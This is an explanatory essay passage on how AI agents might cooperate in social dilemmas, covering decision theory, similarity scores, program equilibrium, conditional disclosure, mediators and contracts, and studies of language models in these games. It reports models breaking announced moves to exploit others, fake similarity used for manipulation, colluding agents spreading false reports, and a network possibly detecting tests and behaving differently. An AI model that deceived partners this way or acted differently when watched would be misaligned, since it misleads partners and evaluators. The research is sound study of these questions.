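The causal side can also point to cases where treating actions as evidence is plainly a mistake. People tend to carry umbrellas when they have seen a bad forecast, so umbrellas predict rain. An agent that learned this pattern from human behavior and then picked up an umbrella for no particular reason should not conclude that it will rain. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a theory of agency on this principle. Its agents treat their own actions as interventions and update their beliefs only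 on how the world responds.

Evidential reasoners can agree that, in the umbrella case, taking the umbrella tells an agent nothing more about the weather if it knows it has seen no forecast. The case of a copy is different because both agents are running the same deliberation, and neither knows the result until it has finished. Their choices therefore remain correlated even after the agent has considered everything it knows about itself, and the disagreement is about what to do with that correlation.

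Developers can sometimes avoid this question. A developer that deploys both agents causes both of their choices, so it has a purely causal reason to give them a policy of cooperating with copies. Two separate developers could use the arrangement studied in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), in which each submits a policy that responds to a signal of how much the two policies differ. If one developer switched to an exploitative policy, the signal would change and the other policy could respond by defecting. Agents that can read each other's code do not need such a signal, but this arrangement works only if both developers can trust it, and the paper does not settle how to construct one they can trust.

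How an agent was trained may also affect how it reasons. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that one common reinforcement learning method produces agents that behave more like causal reasoners, while several others lead to evidential behavior. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable language models viewed evidential decision theory more favorably.

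### An agent that is uncertain about itself

A standard Bayesian agent is uncertain about its surroundings, including its partner, but treats its own policy as separate and free to choose. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe an "embedded" agent that is also uncertain about its own decision procedure. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behavior. The agent updates its beliefs about these universes using both its own actions and its observations.

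For a single simultaneous dilemma, such an agent might consider four possibilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both agents cooperate | 0.4 |
| Both agents defect | 0.4 |
| Only this agent cooperates | 0.1 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 0.1 |

A standard agent with the same overall expectation would think that its partner cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever it does. It would expect a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect. When the embedded agent considers cooperating, it rules out the two hypotheses in which it defects itself, so the probability that its partner cooperates becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. When it considers defecting, that probability is 0.2. It expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Neither agent's choice influences the other's in any of the four universes. The choices are linked only in the agent's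 beliefs, because it doesn't know which universe it is in.

If an agent's beliefs about its own policy were independent of its beliefs about its partner, it would behave exactly like a standard agent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this independence is unrealistic, because AI agents may come from the same base model or arrive separately at similar solutions to the same task. They also prove that a prior favoring simple universes always links the two sets of beliefs, because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents. But the link may be too weak to make cooperation the better choice. If the partner matches the agent's choice 70 percent of the time, cooperating yields 1.4 on average and defecting yields 1.6.

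Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for treating actions as evidence. Doing so opens up new ways to cooperate, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. A causal reasoner can deny that either reason shows cooperating is rational. The cooperation is welcome even if the reasoning behind it is unsound, and a model's difficulty in separating its interventions from other evidence might be a defect, as in the umbrella case.

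### The embedded equilibrium

In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy must be optimal given the true similarities between the agents. An agent considering a different choice must therefore allow for similar agents choosing differently too, whereas Nash equilibrium holds the other agents' strategies fixed. Two exact copies playing the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in an embedded equilibrium but defect in a Nash equilibrium.

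Observed behavior alone can't establish what similar agents would have done if one of them had chosen differently. The embedded equilibrium therefore assumes that all the agents use the same method and the same knowledge to judge these counterfactuals. A weaker version, the subjective embedded equilibrium, lets each agent use its own beliefs about how its choices relate to the others' choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents whose priors contain a grain of truth approach the subjective version in repeated games. Reaching the embedded equilibrium itself requires further conditions.

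The gap matters because an agent's decision can depend on beliefs it never gets to test. Suppose an agent is 98 percent sure that both it and its partner will defect, and gives a probability of 0.5 percent to both cooperating and 1.5 percent to cooperating alone. If it cooperated, it would expect its partner to do the same only a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. So it defects and gets 1, and its prediction comes true. If the two small probabilities were swapped, it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and would cooperate.

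In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to agents built on large pretrained models. When these agents planned optimally in simple social dilemmas, they consistently settled into stable cooperation, where classical theory predicts mutual defection. The paper's explanation is that each agent inferred whether its partner behaved similarly, and took its own inclination to cooperate as a sign that a similar partner would cooperate too.

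According to Kundu and colleagues, some of these agents had a complete history of their play with each other, and others had a record of how both had played separately against the same fixed opponents. Cooperation based on records of separate play is better evidence that agents infer what a partner will do from its similarity to them, because neither agent has done the other a favor to repay. After direct play, ordinary reciprocity could produce much the same behavior.

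### Telling language models how similar they are

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. Kundu and colleagues tested whether telling models how similar the other agent is to them changes this. They told nine models to maximize their own points in a dilemma with the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, and gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs. The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step.

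Six models, among them Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, always defected at a score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at higher scores.

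The models' written reasoning included arguments from both sides of the philosophical dispute. At 80 percent, Haiku sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At other times, it reasoned that two similar agents would both see that defecting is dominant, and defected. GPT-5.4 mini used the second argument even at 100 percent. The models that cooperated nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' combined welfare, so most of this cooperation seems to have been selfish.

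The models most often assumed that a partner would defect if it did not follow their reasoning, which puts the threshold at 50 percent. Their behavior changed with the payoffs roughly as this assumption predicts. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 6, lowers the threshold to 20 percent. Raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10 percent. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. When Gemini reasoned for longer, it switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating as the score rose.

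Other changes had effects that the calculation can't explain. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at zero difference and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. In a three-player game where each player could contribute to a common pool, the calculated threshold was still one half, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time. Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when the prompt said a score existed but was unavailable.

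In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models to find out whether models respond to similar reasoning or merely favor their own kind. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, so they were responding to the expected correlation rather than to the partner being a copy. Relying on correlation is sensible, because copies with different instructions may decide differently. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction about being rational had opposite effects on different model families, so giving two agents the same instruction can make them less alike.

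### What a similarity score measures

A real score has to come from somewhere. Kundu and colleagues calculated scores for five models from their answers to existing tests, either by counting matching answers or by asking each model to judge how similar another was to itself. The judging model saw the other's answers and explanations but not its own answers. The models then played the dilemma knowing only the resulting score. With these payoffs, the average payoff exceeds 1 by exactly the share of moves that are cooperative, which gives these rates:

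| Source of the score | Cooperation with scores from matching answers | Cooperation with scores from models' own judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Decision theory problems | 43% | 55% |
| Hard academic questions | 2% | 62% |

On the academic questions, the models gave such different answers that the calculated scores led them to defect almost every time. When they judged for themselves, they found each other similar and mostly cooperated.

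Part of the reason may be that models lack self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. The correlation between their predictions and their behavior was only 0.04, or 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched the tested model's behavior at least as well as its own did. A model that describes AI assistants in general when it describes itself will tend to find that other assistants resemble it. Poor self-knowledge also weakens the uncontroversial inference from an agent's own type to its partner's, since the agent has to know its own type first.

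Embedded agents avoid some of this difficulty because they use the decision they are reaching as evidence about their partner, so they don't have to describe themselves accurately. Observing a model's behavior can also help. Za and colleagues' method used 5 to 10 scenarios to calibrate its forecasts, and on average explained about half of the variation in a model's behavior in new scenarios.

This kind of cooperation depends on whether the partner responds to similarity in the same way. The calculated similarity scores on moral and personality questions were at least 62 percent for every pair. GPT-5.4 mini still defected at every score in the basic test, so similar moral judgments did not lead to similar play. The highest cooperation rate in any version of the experiment was 80 percent, the rate that would result if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four always cooperated. In each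 game between GPT-5.4 mini and one of the others, it would then get 3 and the other would get 0.

The models were also poor at telling relevant scores from irrelevant ones. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

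### When only one agent believes in the similarity

An agent that overestimates its similarity to its partner risks being exploited. If it thinks its partner will match its choice 80 percent of the time and the true figure is 60 percent, it cooperates expecting an average payoff of 1.6 but gets an average of 1.2, when defecting would have averaged 1.8.

The same mistake does no harm if both agents make it. If two agents both trust a meaningless score of 90 percent and cooperate because of it, each gets 2. The score then predicts their behavior well because both respond to it in the same way. But if one agent realizes that the score is noise, it can defect and get 3, so more careful reasoning by one agent can end cooperation that was based on a shared error.

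An agent can also fake similarity by copying the answers that produce a high score, then defect in the only round without ever having cooperated. In the 1982 models, by contrast, a selfish agent that wants to pass as reciprocal has to keep cooperating, so its partner benefits for most of the game. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents.

Even a genuinely similar partner may not know about the similarity. If it thinks it faces an ordinary stranger, it has a different problem to solve, and the agent's reasoning about similarity is no guide to what it will do. Let *q* be the probability that the partner is genuine and also knows of the similarity. Suppose it then matches the agent's choice with probability *s*, and otherwise defects. Cooperating yields 2*qs*, and defecting yields *q*(3 − 2*s*) + (1 − *q*). Cooperating is better if

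*q*(4*s* − 2) > 1.

When *s* is 0.9, *q* must be above 0.625. Even if a genuine, informed partner would be an exact copy, *q* must be above 0.5.

Higher-order beliefs therefore matter again, since the partner also has to consider whether the agent knows, and so on. But two similar agents in the same position don't have to work through each level separately. Suppose a referee announces the similarity, as in the earlier example of common *p*-belief. An agent that hears the announcement can reason that a partner that also heard it has the same information and the same doubt. The 95 percent confidence in that example is well above the 0.625 needed when *s* is 0.9.

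The shortcut fails if the agents are in different positions. If they confirm their similarity by exchanging messages, as in Rubinstein's game, one of them is always waiting for a reply that the other may have sent. Identical programs with different information can make different choices. Kundu and colleagues avoided this problem by stating in the prompt that the other agent could see the same information.

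Agents that see the same score may still act differently if they interpret it differently. At a score of 60 percent, an agent that reads the score as the chance of its partner following its choice will cooperate, because its threshold is 50 percent. An agent that reads it as the chance of the two choices matching will defect, because its threshold is 75 percent. Kundu and colleagues found that models read an early version of their prompt in at least three incompatible ways, and they rewrote it until one reading predominated. Agents from different developers would need to agree on what the score means before they could rely on it.

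## Can an agent prove that it will reciprocate?

A reciprocal agent loses out when its partner mistakes it for a selfish one. In the sequential dilemma, a first mover that assigns its partner a 0.3 probability of being reciprocal will defect, and a reciprocal second mover then gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The reciprocal second mover would gain by showing its type, but a selfish one would gain even more by convincing the first mover that it is reciprocal.

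### Promises

Suppose the second mover can send a message before play begins. If a promise to reciprocate were enough to raise the first mover's belief above one half, a selfish second mover would make the same promise. The first mover would then learn nothing from the promise, and its belief would stay at 0.3. Game theorists call messages cheap talk when they are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

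Talking about expectations has the same weakness. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, a second mover is more grateful if the first mover cooperated despite doubting that the second would reciprocate, so every first mover has a reason to claim such doubts. Talk is more useful to agents that already know they both want to cooperate, because it can help them settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

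*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 did what they announced. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. How often each model broke its announcements varied greatly between games, from 0 to 61.9 percent of the time for Claude and from 10.2 to 98.6 percent for Llama. Where agents broke them most often, over 90 percent of the breaches were already in the private plan. These plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. The prompts also contrasted the announcement with the "ACTUAL action", which may have encouraged bluffing.

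A high rate of broken announcements is not always a sign of exploitation. In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but the payoff is 3 each if all order cheap meals and only 2 each if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and got 2 each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99.

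In mixed groups, the models treated announcements differently. When a single Llama agent joined four Claude agents and announced first, the Claude agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, while the Llama agent ordered cheaply after hearing their announcements. The Llama agent's payoff averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents' averaged 2.62, and the gap persisted for all ten rounds. Claude and GPT-5.2 agents learned to tell each other truthfully that they would order expensive meals. By the fourth round they were doing so, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 because they now correctly expected each other to defect.

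### Costly signals

A signal can reveal an agent's type if only a reciprocal agent finds it worth the price. Suppose the second mover can publicly give up an amount *k* before play, and the first mover cooperates only if it does. A selfish second mover would get 3 instead of 1, so it would pay up to 2. A reciprocal one that values returning cooperation at *v* would get 2 + *v* instead of 1, so it would pay up to 1 + *v*. The signal therefore separates the types if

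2 < *k* < 1 + *v*.

With *v* = 1.5, a price of 2.2 is worth paying for a reciprocal agent, which ends up with 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3 instead of 1, but not for a selfish agent, which would end up with 0.8. But the price is more than the two agents together gain from cooperating, so their material payoffs total 1.8, compared with 2 under mutual defection.

Signals are less wasteful when the act of signaling is worth more to a reciprocal agent than to a selfish one, like the investment in Sohn and Wu's game. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used this idea to model reassurance between states that distrust each other. Each state privately knows whether it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other. A state that prefers cooperation can show that it does by making a conciliatory gesture that an exploitative state would be unwilling to imitate. Kydd interpreted Soviet concessions at the end of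 the Cold War as gestures of this kind.

A two-round version of the simultaneous dilemma shows how large the gesture must be. Suppose each agent is trustworthy with probability *p* and selfish otherwise. Trustworthy agents get a bonus of 2 when both agents cooperate, so in a single round they cooperate only if *p* is at least one half. Now add an earlier round in which every payoff, including the bonus, is multiplied by *s*. Trustworthy agents cooperate in the first round and selfish ones defect. In the second round, trustworthy agents cooperate only if both agents cooperated in the first.

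A selfish agent that imitates a trustworthy one gives up *s* in the first round. If its partner is trustworthy, which has probability *p*, it gains 2 by exploiting that partner in the second round. So it gains nothing on average by imitating if *s* is at least 2*p*. A trustworthy agent will risk cooperating first if *s* is at most 3*p*/(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is 0.1, cooperating first can prove that an agent is trustworthy only if the stakes of the first round are between 0.2 and 0.375 times those of the second. For any *p* between 0 and one half, some value of *s* meets both conditions.

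Because both agents see both moves, the gesture settles what each believes about the other's type and about the other's beliefs. The agents still have to agree beforehand on how large a gesture must be to deter a selfish agent from making it, and that size depends on the prior and the payoffs. An AI agent's sacrifice must also matter to whoever controls the agent. If an operator can change its agent's instructions after the gesture, the partner needs to learn the operator's type as well as the agent's.

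Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a related process, disarmament, in which agents take turns giving up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking its own. AI agents might do this by adding lines of code that rule out certain strategies. The steps must be arranged so that neither agent ever gains by stopping, which is not always possible.

### Gossip

An agent that has never met its partner may still hear about it from others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in a game where a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't reciprocate directly. After each encounter, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did.

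Suppose donors give only to agents that nobody has reported for refusing. A donor that refuses saves *c* now but loses a benefit of *b* in the next round, when it would have been the recipient. If the next round counts γ times as much as this one, giving is worthwhile when γ is at least *c*/*b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, γ must be at least 1/3. Cooperation still breaks down if the agents know when the game will end, and universal defection is an equilibrium even if the game never ends. The result also depends on honest reports, but a recipient that will never meet the donor again has nothing to gain or lose by telling the truth.

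Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models in this game, with γ at 0.99. Six never cooperated without gossip. With gossip, cooperation rates ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. The lower figures are imprecise because each comes from only five runs. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, while some of the chat models kept cooperating.

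The researchers also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less to the colluders over time. When the researchers replaced written messages with a signal of 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip. One reason may be that a bare report of a refusal doesn't show whether the agent exploited a cooperator or punished a defector.

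An agent can learn from gossip how its partner has behaved, but not why. The reasoning models mostly behaved as selfish agents protecting their reputations would, so even an excellent record does little to predict how a partner will act in the last round.

### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents could also show each other their code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game. The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program in a simultaneous dilemma, each gets 2. A player that submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1.

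This equilibrium is fragile. In Filan's (2026) interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. The method also supports many outcomes besides equal cooperation. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit it to. Players who can read each other's code therefore still have to agree on an outcome.

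*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Its best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to be stuck in a circle, since each will cooperate only if the other does. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows:

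1. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate. The code makes this clear, so the proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. P is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

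Two FairBots don't need identical code, because each checks only what the other will do. The original argument sets no limit on how long they can search for a proof, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends it to programs with limited resources.

### A program that simulates its partner

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that runs its partner's code instead of proving something about it. With a small probability, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it does whatever its partner does against it. Suppose programs A and B both work this way, and the probability is 0.1:

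1. A draws a random number. One time in ten, it cooperates at once.
2. Otherwise, A runs B's code to find out what B would do against A.
3. The simulated B also cooperates at once one time in ten. Otherwise, it runs A's code, and so on.
4. The chain ends when one of the programs cooperates at once. On average, this takes ten programs, counting A itself, and the chance of needing more than 50 is about 0.5 percent.
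5. The program that ran the last simulation sees cooperation and copies it. So does the one before it, and so on back to A.

A and B therefore always cooperate. If B always defected, A would cooperate only one time in ten, and B would average 1.2 instead of the 2 it gets from cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. The program can also cooperate with programs of other designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

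Simulation can make even a selfish agent return cooperation. Suppose the first mover in the sequential dilemma simulates the second mover's reply before moving. A second mover that sees cooperation can't tell whether it is in the simulation or the real game. If it is programmed to return cooperation, the first mover cooperates and the second mover gets 2. If it is programmed to defect, the first mover foresees this and defects, so the second mover gets 1. But if the second mover could recognise the simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

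Games with more players are harder because each program would have to simulate several others, and the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go.

### Why a neural network's weights reveal less

Each of the programs above has its rule written out in a few lines of code. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and none of them shows whether the network returns cooperation. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. The weights also don't include the operator's instructions, which can reverse how a language model plays, or any other software that controls the agent.

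A partner with access to the weights and instructions could still run the network and watch what it does, which would provide evidence but not proof. If the network reciprocated in all of 300 independent trials, the partner could be about 95 percent confident that the network defects less than 1 percent of the time in situations like those tested. The partner would know much less about unfamiliar situations. The network might also detect that it was being tested and behave differently.

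DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that even an agent that runs a simple program must show that the code it has disclosed is the code that controls its behavior. They also doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

### Disclosing private information conditionally

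If agents could prove their types with no downside, all reciprocal second movers would do so, and a first mover could treat silence as a sign of selfishness. Economists call this process unraveling. It can fail when the proof would also reveal something that the partner could exploit. An AI agent that disclosed its full instructions to show that it reciprocates might also reveal the lowest price its operator would accept.

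DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little territory, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

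Their solution is a device that discloses an agent's private information only to a partner whose own device will disclose in return and carry out an agreed action. In the example, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 had committed to a fair division and to not attacking. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every type of every agent at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes all efficient outcomes, in which no one could do better without making someone else worse off.

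They also describe a program that works like Oesterheld's, except that instead of cooperating, it discloses its private information and carries out the agreed action. Because it does this unconditionally with a small probability, a partner can gain a little by cheating. If that probability is 0.01 and the highest payoff is 3, the gain is at most about 0.06 by their formula. To keep private information from leaking as soon as agents share their code, they suggest that copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out information that the other agent had refused to disclose.

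Conditional disclosure can therefore reveal an agent's type as well as its strategy. But DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that agents share a prior over types and can verify each other's devices. They write that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this.

### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts avoid much of the problem by making the partner's type matter less. A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In the simultaneous dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing its own move. If its partner doesn't, delegating has the same result as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting,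 whatever it believes about its partner.

A contract can change the payoffs so that selfish agents cooperate. Suppose it requires an agent that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 1.5. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, so even two selfish agents that know nothing about each other's types will cooperate after signing. In the sequential dilemma, the same payment makes a selfish second mover return cooperation. Any payment above 1 is enough, and neither agent has to pay if both cooperate, whereas a costly signal lowers the sender's payoff even then.

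Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediators and contracts with repetition and reputation. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

- the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other;
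- a trust game with simultaneous moves;
- a three-player game of contributing to a common pool.

In the repetition condition, two or three models played together repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. In the reputation conditions, the models changed partners every round and saw a record of each new partner's recent games. A fuller version of the record also showed how the new partner's earlier partners had behaved with others. In the mediation and contract conditions, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the models voted on which to use. Each model could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

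The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not tested |
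| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, although the margins of error for mediation and repetition overlap. Cooperation was much lower under reputation, where partners changed every round, even though the models could see each other's records. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, provided reputation uses the fuller record and another round is likely enough. The differences must therefore come from how well the models used the mechanisms. Under reputation, 58 percent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism.

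In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand because they state the new incentives directly, whereas a record has to be interpreted. Tewolde also warns against judging a kind of mechanism by a single implementation. The reputation conditions gave models no way to agree on how to interpret a record. Zhu and colleagues' agents could judge each other in their messages, and they often cooperated at much higher rates. But the two studies used different models and games, and future rounds mattered more in Zhu and colleagues' game.

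The models were fairly good at designing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 percent of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better at first. Contracts did not benefit all models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

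Both mechanisms need enforcement, which the experiment provided automatically. A mediator must control the moves of the agents that delegate to it and follow its published plan. A contract needs someone who can observe what each agent did, decide whether it counts as defection, and collect the payment. This may be easy when a delivery is missed on a trading platform that holds a deposit, but much harder when the quality of work is disputed. Agents then have to trust whoever enforces the agreement, though they no longer need accurate beliefs about each other's types.
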